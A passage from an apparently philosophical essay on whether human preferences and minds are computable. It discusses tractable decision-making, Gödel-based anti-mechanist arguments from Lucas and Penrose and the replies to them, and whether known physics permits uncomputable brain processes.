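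This greedy method won't always find the optimum, but Camara shows that it secures at least half of the highest expected utility if more is never worse and the person's gains have diminishing returns. For utilities like the square root, no tractable rule that fits the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction, however small, once there are enough decisions. This is because any such rule treats many of the decisions separately, and we can offer the urn tickets in those decisions. The result relies on a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

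The greedy method breaks the third von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom because each decision takes absolute priority over the ones after it, so an outside observer would not recognise the woman as an expected utility maximiser. But she can run the greedy method alongside any fast rule that meets the axioms, then pick whichever result has the higher expected utility by her own standard. She then never does worse than with that rule alone, and sometimes does better.

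We therefore can't infer the square root from her choices if she behaves sensibly, even though she uses it to evaluate them. Her choices violate some of the axioms, although her preferences satisfy them all.

### People packing knapsacks

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) tested whether problems that are hard for computers are also hard for people. They gave 20 people two attempts at each of eight knapsack problems, with up to four minutes per attempt. Pay for each attempt ranged from $0 to $4 and rose with the value of the items selected.

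Participants found the best selection in 37.4% of attempts, while trial and error would have found it in about 10%. The success rate ranged from 2.7% for the hardest problem to 74.4% for the easiest, and it fell as the number of items rose. It also fell as difficulty rose on a measure based on an algorithm by Sartaj Sahni. The algorithm tries every group of k items as a start and fills the remaining space greedily. A problem's difficulty is the smallest k for which the algorithm finds the best selection. For the suitcase above, the difficulty is 1, because starting with the boots leads to the coat. An earlier experiment with 124 people and the same eight problems showed the same relation.

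People's selections were worth 97.4% of the best possible value on average, compared with 85.3% for knapsacks filled at random. They came closest to the best value on the problems that the fewest people solved, perhaps because those problems had many selections that were nearly as good. Of the participants who found the best selection at the first attempt, 31.2% missed it at the second. Murawski and Bossaerts take this as a sign that people mostly didn't know when they had succeeded, though more than two thirds did find it again.

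Sahni's measure depends on one algorithm. According to *Carsten Murawski's research overview*, later studies led by Pablo Franco found that properties of the problems themselves predicted how long people worked on a problem and how likely they were to solve it. The participants answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether any selection within the weight limit reaches a given value. These questions are easy if the target is very low or very high, and hardest near the point where about half of all randomly generated problems have a solution. In one of the studies, 47 people worked on two other hard problems, finding short routes through 20 cities and setting switches so that every bulb in a row lights up. They spent more time on the hard cases but got fewer of them right.

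The experiments show that computer scientists' measures of difficulty apply to people as well, but they don't test what happens as problems grow without limit. The eight knapsack problems had an average of 1,381 ways to fill the knapsack until nothing more would fit, which an ordinary computer could check in an instant. The participants were limited mainly by their working memory and arithmetic, and they were also reluctant to remove items they had packed early on.

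### The tractable cognition thesis

Van Rooij has turned these limits into a general principle for psychology. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) argues that because humans have limited resources, a theory that describes a mental ability as computing a function can be true of people only if that function is tractable.

Many cognitive scientists equate "tractable" with "computable in polynomial time", which van Rooij considers too strict. Suppose the woman's 50 decisions fall into ten groups of five and affect each other only within a group. She can find the best plan by evaluating 32 combinations in each group, or 320 in all. The time needed grows exponentially with the size of the groups but only in proportion to their number, so the problem is manageable as long as the groups are small. Computer scientists call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable, and van Rooij proposes this as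 the standard for human cognition. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews several abilities that meet this looser standard but not the polynomial one. It also describes a case of social reasoning in which the difficulty people experienced did not match the computational complexity.

Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham argue that heuristics, or rules of thumb, can't explain how people compute an intractable function. If a rule of thumb sometimes gives a different answer from the function, whoever uses it isn't computing that function, and the theory needs revising. This is their response to the common claim that the exact problem's intractability doesn't matter because people use heuristics. Friedman and Savage defended expected utility by saying that people only behave *as if* they computed it. Van Rooij, Wright, Kwisthout and Wareham examine the five most sensible readings of "as if"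 and conclude that none of them avoids the problem.

Fast algorithms for the knapsack problem can get within any chosen percentage of the best value, which supports those who object that people only need to get close. But for some other problems, even a rough approximation is NP-hard. In a talk announced by the ILLC, a research institute in Amsterdam, van Rooij called it misleading to say that approximation or settling for "good enough" is relatively easy in general.

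The definition of tractability also depends on the worst cases, which may rarely occur in ordinary life. Camara imagines an algorithm that takes a minute for 99% of problems and a year for the rest. Someone who stops it after a minute, and picks any option if it hasn't finished, would still choose optimally 99% of the time. Camara suggests that we should perhaps call that rational. I find no general reply to this objection, because whether hard cases are rare depends on what people have to decide.

 

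### Wanting what one cannot find in time

If we replace "computable" with "tractable", the first premise of the transfer argument becomes that human minds can compute only what is tractable. This is easier to defend than the original premise because it doesn't depend on whether the physics of the brain is computable. Camara only has to assume that people, even with computers to help them, can't quickly solve problems that everyone so far has failed to solve. If someone could, we would soon notice, because we could translate a company's scheduling problem into a menu of tickets, ask that person to choose, and check whether the resulting schedule beat all known ones. No comparable test could show that someone solves the halting problem, because we can't confirm most of their answers about programs that run forever.

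The second premise, that a tractable agent can't have preferences of some kind K, now rests on a conjecture, and in most of the examples it is false of preferences in the ordinary sense. The woman with the urn tickets can compare any two combinations with a pocket calculator. Her utility function and her ranking of pairs are both tractable. Only the search for the best of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations can be intractable.

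Murawski and Bossaerts argue instead that if an optimisation problem is intractable, the preferences behind it are "effectively incomplete", and that this undermines decision theory even as a description of what people do. But completeness only requires that an agent can compare any two options. The participants in their study could tell which of two packed knapsacks was worth more by reading the totals on the screen, so their preferences had no gap even when they failed to think of a better selection.

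A strict behaviourist has to say that the woman doesn't prefer what the square root ranks higher, because her choices across all menus don't fit it. But no record of her behaviour would force us to agree. Camara reports a 2011 result by Echenique, Golovin and Wierman for consumers who choose within a budget: if any utility function fits a finite set of choices, a tractable one does too. Her behaviour also supports the square root directly, because if we show her a better combination than the one she picked, she will want to swap. She can verify for herself that it is better, whereas the quiz contestant who pressed the wrong button had to take the quizmaster's word for it when a program ran forever.

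With some preferences, even comparing two options is intractable. Suppose a courier wants to work in a district where some route of less than 100 km passes every address. A fast algorithm that ranked every pair of districts for her would solve a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is also NP-hard. If a colleague shows her a 98 km route, she can confirm that the district qualifies by adding up the distances. If no route is shorter than 100 km, she might not find out in her lifetime, though an exhaustive search would eventually show this.

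Almost everyone would agree that the courier can want this. She is in much the same position as the collector who wants programs that run forever. Each can recognise one answer when it turns up but may die waiting for the other. A defender of the original transfer argument can point out that a computer would answer the courier's question, given enough time. But the courier doesn't have that time, so being able to reach the answer can't be what makes her preference possible.

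## A mathematician judging that a Gödel sentence is true

The collector can't learn by watching a program that it will run forever, but sometimes she can prove it. A program that looks for an even prime number greater than 2 never stops, because 2 divides every even number. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no fixed list of axioms and rules is enough to prove all facts of this kind, and he gave a recipe for finding a fact that a given list misses. Some philosophers have concluded that people aren't machines, because people can follow the recipe. If they are right, human minds aren't computable, and the first premise of the transfer argument is false.

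### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system has an exact language, a set of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences, and a program can check whether any text is a proof in it. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe how to add and multiply whole numbers. One of them is x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(y) is the number after y. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Euclidean geometry, for example, has a complete set of axioms. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic is complete.

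The halting problem gives a quick reason to expect this. Whenever a program halts, PA can prove that it does, because the proof can simply list the program's steps. Suppose PA could also prove, for every program that runs forever, that it does. Then, for any program P, a machine could go through PA's proofs one by one until it found a proof of either "P halts" or "P never halts". If PA proves only truths, this would solve the halting problem, which no machine can do. So some programs run forever even though PA can't prove that they do.

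Gödel's proof came before the halting problem was posed, and in it he constructed a specific sentence that the system can't prove. He began by giving every formula a number. For example, if the symbol 0 has code 1 and = has code 2, then "0 = 0" can have the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and we can recover the formula by factoring 90. Since checking a proof is mechanical, there is an arithmetical formula, Prov(n), that is true exactly when the system can prove the sentence with number n.

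The last ingredient is self-reference. Take a formula with a gap x, such as "x is even", and put the formula's own number into the gap. If the formula has number x, let diag(x) be the number of the resulting sentence. The formula

not Prov(diag(x))

also has a number, which we can call g. Putting g into its gap gives the Gödel sentence G:

not Prov(diag(g))

By definition, diag(g) is the number of the sentence we get by putting g into the gap of formula g. That sentence is G, so G is true exactly when the system can't prove G.

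If the system proved G, it could also check that proof step by step and so prove Prov(diag(g)). This contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, which makes G true. To show that the system can't prove the negation of G either, Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser later found another sentence for which consistency is enough.

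The second incompleteness theorem follows from the first. The system can reproduce the reasoning in the last paragraph and prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that it is consistent.

A program can go through all of a system's proofs and halt if it finds a contradiction. The system is consistent if and only if this program runs forever. So a mathematician who judges that PA is consistent, and therefore that its Gödel sentence is true, is judging a program of the kind the collector wants to own.

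Mathematicians can often prove statements that a particular system can't. Koellner (2018) explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that the consistency of PA is a theorem of a stronger system that also deals with sets of numbers. The stronger system can't prove its own consistency, but an even stronger one can, and so on without end.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that Gödel's theorem refutes mechanism, the view that a machine could be a complete model of the mind. The argument that Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, gives has four steps:

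1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. We can write these down as the axioms and rules of a formal system, and then the sentences that the machine can produce as true are the system's theorems.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, the system has a Gödel sentence that the machine can't produce as true.
3. We can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that this sentence is true.
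4. So there is something that a mind can do and this machine can't. Since this holds for every machine, no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas compares the dispute to a game. The mechanist first presents a machine, and Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may add that sentence to the machine's axioms, but this creates a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. A machine that adds its own Gödel sentences automatically still has one it cannot prove, because the rule for adding them is part of its description. Letting the machine choose at random between permitted steps doesn't help either, because a formal system can allow all of them.

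Turing considered an objection of this kind in 1950. He replied that we can only score a "petty triumph" over one machine at a time, and that another machine might answer correctly. Lucas answers that if a mind can do even one trivial thing that a given machine can't, then the mind isn't that machine. He isn't asking whether minds are superior to machines.

*Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), an early reply to Lucas, objects that his proof looks like a logical conjuring trick. The sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" illustrates the point. It is true, and everyone else can assert it, but Lucas would contradict himself if he did. Nobody would conclude that Lucas had a different kind of mind from his readers, since a person can be unable to assert a sentence consistently just because it is about them.

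### Knowing that the machine is consistent

The more damaging reply concerns the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To do better than the machine, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. McCarthy (2018) writes in *Normativity and mechanism* that Putnam's response is widely taken to be decisive.

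Koellner uses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to show how much knowledge this would take. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain program, which searches for a counterexample, never halts. Suppose a machine reasons from the axioms of PA together with the Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, the program finds a counterexample and PA can prove that it does, so the machine is inconsistent. If the hypothesis is true, all the machine's axioms are true, so it is consistent. Anyone who knows whether this machine is consistent therefore also knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and nobody knows that yet.

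To win Lucas's game against every machine, even an ideal mathematician with unlimited time would have to be able to tell which formal systems are consistent. Koellner points out that this ability amounts to an oracle that identifies programs that never halt. No machine can do this for every program, so assuming that the mathematician can do it means assuming that her mind isn't a machine, which is what Lucas is trying to prove.

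Paul Benacerraf gave the other half of the reply in 1967. Lucas can identify a machine's Gödel sentence only if he has a description of the machine. He may therefore be a machine without being able to find out which one, or he may have a description of the machine he is without being able to prove that the machine is consistent.

### Mistakes and corrections

Turing gave another answer in a 1947 lecture. Theorems like Gödel's limit machines that never make mistakes, but they don't determine how intelligent a machine that is sometimes wrong can be. Human mathematicians make mistakes too, so it is unfair to demand perfection only of the machine.

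Lucas reports Putnam's suggestion that people are inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, because everything follows from a contradiction. Lucas objects that people aren't willing to assert just anything, and that when they notice a contradiction, they regard it as a mistake and withdraw one side. He concludes that people are fallible rather than inconsistent, and that "a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Goedel's results".

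This last claim depends on which of the machine's statements we count. The logician Hartley Rogers had proposed a machine that adopts unproved sentences provisionally and drops them if they lead to contradictions. Lucas worries that it might adopt the negation of its Gödel sentence. He adds that if the machine chooses new axioms by definite rules, we can apply Gödel's method to those rules too.

But suppose a machine believes that each program will run forever, and drops that belief only if it sees the program halt. This is like the program that displayed −10 until it saw a button pressed. For every formal system, the machine believes that a program searching for a contradiction in that system never halts. It keeps this belief forever if the system is consistent, and eventually drops it if the system isn't. Gödel's theorem applies to a set of sentences if a program can list them, but no program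 can list the beliefs that this machine will keep forever, because such a list would solve the halting problem. We can still construct a sentence about the beliefs that the machine will keep, but that sentence is more complicated than "program P never halts", and the machine has no belief about it.

This machine is a poor model of a mathematician, since its only reason for its beliefs is that nothing has refuted them so far. Lucas could insist that mathematicians see that arithmetic is consistent. But he admits that naive set theory, which had seemed like common sense, turned out to be inconsistent, and that we can't be completely sure that arithmetic is consistent. If it turned out not to be, he says, we would reject the faulty axioms and look for better ones, but a machine can do that too.

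McCarthy broadly agrees with Putnam but thinks that models of mathematical reasoning in which beliefs can be withdrawn significantly change the debate. He also requires that the different ways such a reasoner's beliefs could develop fit together in a particular way. He argues that a model that meets this requirement and uses a computable rule to revise beliefs can't capture some very elementary inductive inferences. This argument differs from Lucas's, and it depends on whether human reasoners meet the requirement.

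### Gödel's either-or

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in a lecture in 1951. Koellner restates it in terms of three sets of arithmetical sentences. T is the set of all true sentences. F is the set of sentences that a given machine can prove. K is the set of sentences that an ideal mathematician could prove with unlimited time and memory and without ever making a mistake, so everything in K is true. Gödel made three claims:

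1. If F contains only truths, it doesn't contain all of them.
2. If the ideal mathematician can prove that F contains only truths, she can prove something that isn't in F.
3. Either no machine proves exactly the sentences in K, or there is an arithmetical sentence that she can neither prove nor refute.

The second claim is Lucas's argument with the missing condition added. The third is known as Gödel's disjunction. To prove it, suppose some machine proves exactly the sentences in K. Everything the machine proves is then true, so the machine is consistent, and the sentence stating its consistency is true. By the second incompleteness theorem, the machine can't prove that sentence, so the ideal mathematician can't either. She also can't prove its negation, because the negation is false, so she could never settle the question, even with unlimited time.

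Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that reason can settle every mathematical question, but he didn't claim to have proved either. He also thought both alternatives count against materialism. If no machine matches the mind, he argued, the mind's work can't be reduced to the brain's, because the brain seems to be a finite machine. He also argued that if we can never settle some mathematical questions, mathematical facts must exist independently of us, since a creator would know everything about his own creations.

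Neither inference is safe. The first depends on an assumption about the brain that Gödel's theorems don't address. The second requires that we always know what follows from the rules we invent, but people invented chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

Someone who believes that human minds are computable can therefore accept the second alternative, that some program runs forever although no human could ever prove it. This is disappointing for the collector, but she had no guarantee of a proof for every one of her programs.

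### Knowing that one is a machine, but not which

The logician William Reinhardt formalized this discussion in the 1980s. He and others added axioms for what the ideal mathematician can prove to the axioms of arithmetic. Koellner uses a version that also contains axioms for truth. In this version, the ideal mathematician can prove every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. If she can prove A and can prove "if A, then B", she can prove B. Everything she can prove is true, and whenever she can prove something, she can also prove that she can. These assumptions are extravagant, but Koellner grants them because they make the case against mechanism easier to make.

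Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction from these axioms. He and Timothy Carlson also found out which forms of mechanism the axioms allow.

| Form of mechanism | Result |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what she can prove | Consistent with the axioms (Reinhardt) |
| She can prove that some machine does this | Consistent with the axioms (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that she can prove does this | Contradicts the axioms (Reinhardt) |

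The last row leads to a contradiction. Suppose she can prove that machine M proves exactly what she can. Since she also knows that she can prove only truths, she can prove that M proves only truths and is therefore consistent. But then M can also prove its own consistency, which no consistent machine can do.

The second and third rows differ in whether the ideal mathematician knows which Turing machine she is. She could know that she is a Turing machine as long as she doesn't know which one, just as a man can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one. Koellner suggests that people who thought they had refuted mechanism may have confused these two claims.

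The axioms don't prove mechanism either. They still hold if the ideal mathematician can prove every truth, in which case no machine could match her. So the axioms prove the disjunction but leave open which side is true. According to Koellner, proving that minds aren't machines requires stronger assumptions or an entirely new framework.

### Penrose's two arguments

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose argued in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that people don't discover mathematical truths by following an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. This is the same as Gödel's second claim, and Penrose's opponents can accept it. Penrose also had to rule out the possibility that people use a sound algorithm without being able to know it is sound. He argued that we could see that such an algorithm's axioms were true and its rules valid, because mathematicians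 don't rely on dubious rules.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, objects that the algorithm might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a sentence and eventually prints "yes" or "no", so it needn't look like a system of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any such program into an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but those rules could be as complicated as the original program, leaving us no way to check that they were valid.

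Penrose (1996) replied that such an algorithm is possible but far-fetched, because it would have to handle questions that go beyond standard set theory, and our ancestors' survival never depended on those. He argued that natural selection must have favoured a general ability to understand, which he takes to be uncomputable. But selection could also have favoured a computable general ability, and our ancestors' having no use for set theory doesn't help us decide between the two.

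The second argument avoids the need to inspect the algorithm. In it, F is a formal system, and "I am F" is short for "F contains every method of proof that human beings can in principle use". Penrose then reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On my supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is also sound.
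3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. I have just worked out that if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. If F contains all my methods, it can prove this too. F′, which also has the axiom "I am F", can therefore prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. No sound system can do that, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other system.

Chalmers has the argument assume "I know that I am F", which would show only that people can't know which system they are. Penrose insists that he needs only to suppose that he is F. His argument would then show that people aren't any formal system they could describe, whether or not they believed they were.

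Chalmers thinks that the trouble lies in the first step, where Penrose assumes that his own methods are sound. To show this, he considers a reasoner who can do arithmetic, draws simple consequences from her beliefs and knows which beliefs she has. She is also certain that she doesn't believe a contradiction. Chalmers never assumes that she is computable. Using Gödel's method, we can construct a sentence C for which she can prove

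C is true ⇔ I do not believe C

She now reasons that if she believed C, she would also believe that she believed it. But C implies that she doesn't believe it, so she would believe a contradiction. Since she is certain that she doesn't believe a contradiction, she concludes that she doesn't believe C. That makes C true, so she now believes it, and she has contradicted herself.

Any reasoner who is certain of her own consistency in this way faces this difficulty, even if her mind can do things that no Turing machine can. So Penrose can't conclude from the contradiction alone that he isn't a machine. Chalmers would instead give up the claim to certainty, and accept that people may be sound but can't know it beyond all doubt.

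Penrose answered that a reasoner can trust herself if we limit what she makes claims about. He imagines a reasoner who has an oracle and claims only that certain programs never halt. She can safely believe that all these claims are true, because C isn't a claim of this kind. So he takes "sound" to mean "never wrong in claiming that a program runs forever".

But with this narrower meaning, the second step no longer works. Suppose F proves the conditional "if I am F, then program P never halts" although P does halt. The conditional isn't a claim that some program never halts, so F might still be sound in the narrow sense. But once we add the axiom "I am F", the system proves that P never halts, which is false. To rule this out, Penrose would have to know that the conditionals F proves beginning with "if I am F" are also true, and these are about what human beings can prove.

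Shapiro presents a similar dilemma in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*. Penrose's argument seems to need notions of truth and knowability that apply to all sentences, including sentences about truth and knowability. If so, its premises contradict each other. The usual ways of restricting these notions either make the reasoning invalid or require assumptions that a mechanist needn't share.

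Gödel had hoped that progress on such paradoxes would one day yield a proof that the mind isn't a machine. Logicians now have several consistent theories of truth that apply to sentences about truth, and Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, extends one of them to cover what an ideal mathematician can prove. The resulting system, DTK, proves Gödel's disjunction. *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* reports that Koellner found two illegitimate steps in Penrose's argument, one inferring from a sentence that it is true and the other inferring from a sentence that it is provable. In DTK, these steps are legitimate only for sentences that are definitely true or false, and Koellner holds that the sentences Penrose needs are not. The *Analysis* defends Penrose by interpreting these sentences as being about arithmetic, which would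 make both steps legitimate, but it concedes that the argument is partly inconclusive.

*Penrose New Argument and Paradox* concludes, more negatively, that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. It does describe a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but only because of a feature that the paper considers pathological. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, points out that no mathematical argument that thought is uncomputable has been as generally accepted as the proof about the halting problem.

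### A power over arithmetic

Even a successful argument of this kind would be about the ideal mathematician. Real mathematicians prove only finitely many theorems, so a program could store those theorems in a table, just as it could store a person's choices. Penrose grants that it may seem reasonable to think actual mathematicians are computational even though the ideal they strive for isn't. But he asks how they could strive for an uncomputable ideal, and recognise their errors by comparing their work with it, if they were only computers.

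Penrose suggests that a computable agent can't aim at a standard that no algorithm can apply. The collector's case raises the same question without Gödel's theorem. If a program that corrects itself as she does would share her aim, then mathematicians' efforts to correct their errors are no evidence that their minds are uncomputable. If the program wouldn't share it, her aim is as good evidence of an uncomputable mind as anything mathematicians do.

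A proof that no machine matches the ideal mathematician would also not show how much she can do. Gödel noted that both sides of his disjunction could be true. In that case, no machine would prove exactly the sentences that she can prove, but there would still be questions she could not answer. She might be unable to tell that certain programs run forever, and she could lose money in the quiz about halting programs.

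Penrose expects to find the source of the mathematician's ability to see that a Gödel sentence is true in physics that we don't yet understand. Whatever its source, it would be an ability to prove sentences about numbers. Koellner sets aside other abilities of the mind, such as making normative judgements or falling in love. A mathematician who could see the truth of every Gödel sentence might still care only about coffee, tea and water, and rank them in that order. Her utility function would then fit in a table with three rows.

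## A human brain under known physics

Gödel's theorems leave open whether human minds are computable. The main argument that they are is that the brain is a physical object, and a computer can simulate any physical object as accurately as we like, so a computer can simulate a brain. Myrvold, in *Computability in Quantum Mechanics*, credits the logician Hao Wang with pointing out that this argument depends on two assumptions. One is physicalism, the view that the activity of the brain is enough to account for intelligent behaviour. The other is that an algorithm can capture what physical objects do, which Wang called "algorithmism of the physical". Philosophers have discussed the first at length, but people who use the argument often leave the second unstated.

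### Which physical thesis the argument needs

The second assumption goes well beyond the Church-Turing thesis, which covers only what a clerk could work out by rote with pencil and paper. Copeland points out that the answers to the halting problem form a definite pattern, so it is at least logically possible that a law of nature follows it.

Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish three claims about physics that people often run together:

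- The modest thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes. Robin Gandy defended a version of it in 1980.
- The bold thesis is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. It goes back to papers that Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch published in 1985.
- The super-bold thesis is that an algorithm can also answer every question about how a physical system behaves, including questions about its whole future.

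The argument about brains needs the bold thesis, at least for brains. The modest thesis is too weak because it applies only to systems that compute. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, defends the modest thesis and distinguishes it from the bold one. According to a critic's blog, *On Computation* (2013), he counts a physical process as a computation only if a finite observer can use it to obtain the values of a function. So if brains contained an uncomputable process that nobody could use this way, the modest thesis might still be true, but no Turing machine could simulate a brain.

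Simulating a brain doesn't require the super-bold thesis, because a simulation only has to follow the brain from moment to moment. Copeland and Shagrir illustrate the difference with Cristopher Moore's system, in which a particle bouncing between mirrors imitates a universal Turing machine. A computer can follow the particle from bounce to bounce, though no algorithm can determine in general whether it will ever reach a certain region.

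Gandy proved that a Turing machine can simulate any machine that works in discrete steps, assuming that the machine's parts can't be smaller than some fixed size and that no signal travels faster than some fixed speed. The next state of each part then depends only on a limited number of neighbours, so a Turing machine can work through the parts one at a time. The proof doesn't cover analogue machines, and Copeland and Shagrir note that the nervous system may have analogue components.

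The best-known proposed counterexamples to the modest thesis rely on general relativity. A traveller carries a computer that displays "never halts" and leaves a second computer behind to run the program in question. In certain spacetimes, the second computer can run forever, and any signal it sends will still reach the traveller within a finite time, such as an hour. If the program halts, the second computer sends a signal that changes the traveller's display to "halts". After the hour, the display is correct. The program that displayed −10 until it detected a button press used the same method, but there was no time after which its answer was certain to be final.

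István Németi and his colleagues suggested using huge, slowly rotating black holes for this. Critics object that the spacetime would compress the signal to such high energies that it might destroy the receiver, and that the second computer would need unlimited memory. Copeland and Shagrir consider all three theses open empirical hypotheses. But brains on Earth don't depend on black holes, so anyone who argues that they are uncomputable has to find the uncomputable step in more ordinary physics.

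### Continuous quantities

The voltage across the membrane of a nerve cell seems to vary continuously, and most real numbers are uncomputable. Piccinini argues that if our theories are correct, most physical processes turn one uncomputable quantity into another, so the bold thesis is false. Copeland and Shagrir reply that it is false only if we require exact values. Their version of the thesis requires only a simulation to any specified accuracy. We can add two voltages to within 0.01 if we know each to within 0.005, even if no program could print all their digits.

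The equation for waves in three-dimensional space raises a harder problem. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a computable initial wave from which this equation produces uncomputable values at a later time. A simplified version shows how. Take a wave that starts at rest, and whose height f(r) depends only on the distance r from a central point. If the wave travels one metre per second, its height at the centre after one second is

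f(1) + f′(1)

where f′(1) is the slope of the initial wave one metre from the centre. The slope comes in because the wave closes in on a single point from all directions. Distance times height behaves like an ordinary wave on a string, and to get back to the height at the centre we have to divide by a distance close to zero, which turns a small difference into a slope.

Now we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. For every program k that halts, we add a ripple to the initial wave, where n is the number of steps that the program takes:

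(1/2ᵏ) × (1/2ⁿ) × sin(2ⁿ(r − 1))

We let the ripples fade out smoothly far from r = 1. The initial wave is computable because programs that take many steps to halt add only tiny ripples. If we run the first 20 programs for 20 steps each, we know the wave's height everywhere to within a millionth. But at r = 1, the ripple for program k has a height of zero and a slope of exactly 1/2ᵏ, however small the ripple is. The wave's height at the centre after one second is therefore the sum of 1/2ᵏ over all programs that halt. In binary, digit k of this number is 1 if program k halts and 0 if it doesn't, so a machine that could compute the number could solve the halting problem.

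It would be hard to build a device that uses this wave. A program that halts after 1,000 steps adds a ripple less than 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ of a metre high, which no apparatus could produce or detect, yet the ripple raises the later wave at the centre by 1/2ᵏ. The height at the centre is therefore extremely sensitive to errors in the initial wave. Myrvold appeals to a "principle of regularity", under which we can test a quantitative prediction only if small changes in the initial conditions barely affect it, since nobody can set up those conditions exactly. Pour-El and Richards themselves linked this sensitivity to uncomputability by proving that, under mild conditions, a linear equation of this kind always turns computable data into computable solutions if and only if the solutions depend continuously on the data.

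Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, considers three ways to build a "wave computer" from the example. We could set up the initial wave exactly, but measurements can guarantee only finitely many of its properties. We could set up closer and closer approximations to its height, but then the later waves needn't approach the right one. Or we could match the slopes as well as the heights. The later waves would then approach the right one, but we would need the correct slope at r = 1 to begin with, which is the number we wanted the waves to compute. Weihrauch and Zhong (1999), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, prove that a machine can compute the later wave if it receives the slopes of the initial wave along with its heights.

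Itamar Pitowsky, a philosopher of physics whose work Copeland and Shagrir discuss, agreed that such an initial wave would hardly arise naturally, but still thought the example showed that physical processes don't necessarily preserve computability. Being able to write down a law doesn't guarantee that it produces only computable behaviour, so we have to check the laws that matter for brains.

Most of what happens in a brain is chemistry, which consists largely of electrons and atomic nuclei attracting and repelling each other. Baez (1983), in *Recursivity in Quantum Mechanics*, proved that the quantum evolution of any number of these particles is computable from their initial state, their masses and charges, and Planck's constant. The theorem therefore covers the roughly 6 × 10²⁶ electrons and nuclei in a brain's weight of water, though that number would be an obstacle for any real computer.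 The problem that Pour-El and Richards found doesn't arise here, because the measurable averages in quantum mechanics depend on the whole wave and aren't affected by an uncomputable value at a single point.

Baez's theorem includes only electrical forces and ignores relativity. It also depends on which forces are involved, since Becker and Hansen (2020) show in *Computing solutions of Schrödinger equations on unbounded domains* that no algorithm solves all equations of this type. Myrvold nevertheless finds no testable prediction of quantum mechanics that is uncomputable when the data are computable. He warns that most known results concern linear equations, and that examples that violate regularity may be the easiest to find.

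A brain may also magnify small differences. If an error doubles at every step, we need 100 more binary digits of the initial state to predict 100 steps further ahead. A simulation can read in those digits as it needs them. But if a voltage in the brain started at an uncomputable value, its digits could gradually affect behaviour, and a program with only a finite description of the initial state would eventually run out of them. A neural network with exact real-valued weights would use such digits by design. In a warm brain, random collisions between molecules swamp all but the first few digits, so any later digits the brain magnifies are mostly noise.

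### Chance

Pruss (2022) points out that an endless series of fair coin tosses is uncomputable with probability one, because there are far more possible series than programs. If noise in a brain produced endless random bits, no program could reproduce the entire sequence. Copeland and Shagrir accept that unlimited genuine randomness would refute the bold thesis, but they disagree about the modest one. Copeland holds that a computer with a random element would refute it too, while Shagrir denies that such a computer computes the sequence it produces.

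In 1956, Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro studied what a Turing machine can do if it can flip a coin whose probability of heads is computable, such as 1/2 or 1/3. Their result implies that if the machine has a nonzero chance of getting a function right on every input, an ordinary Turing machine can compute that function without a coin.

The proof is easy if the machine succeeds more than half the time. We go through all possible series of tosses, simulate what the machine does with each, and add up the probabilities of the series that lead to each answer. Eventually one answer's total exceeds 1/2, and that answer must be right. If the machine succeeds less often, there is still some finite run of tosses after which it is more likely than not to succeed. We can write that run into the program and proceed as before.

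This is compatible with Pruss's point. A machine that prints its coin tosses will almost certainly print an uncomputable sequence, but it has no chance of printing one that we choose in advance, so the collector couldn't use it to sort her programs.

The result requires the probability of heads to be computable. If it were an uncomputable number such as Ω, the probability that a random program halts, we could slowly learn more and more of Ω's digits by tossing the coin and counting heads. Someone who tossed the coin once a second for 80 years would learn the probability to within about 1/100,000, or roughly 16 binary digits. Nothing known about nerve cells suggests that they contain a source with such a bias.

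We can therefore state the transfer argument's premise in terms of probabilities. Suppose a woman picks coffee seven mornings out of ten and tea on the others, and her choice on a given morning depends on molecular noise. A preference consists of dispositions, and a simulation with its own random numbers can have the same dispositions as she does, even though it won't predict what she drinks on a particular morning.

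### Gravity and microtubules

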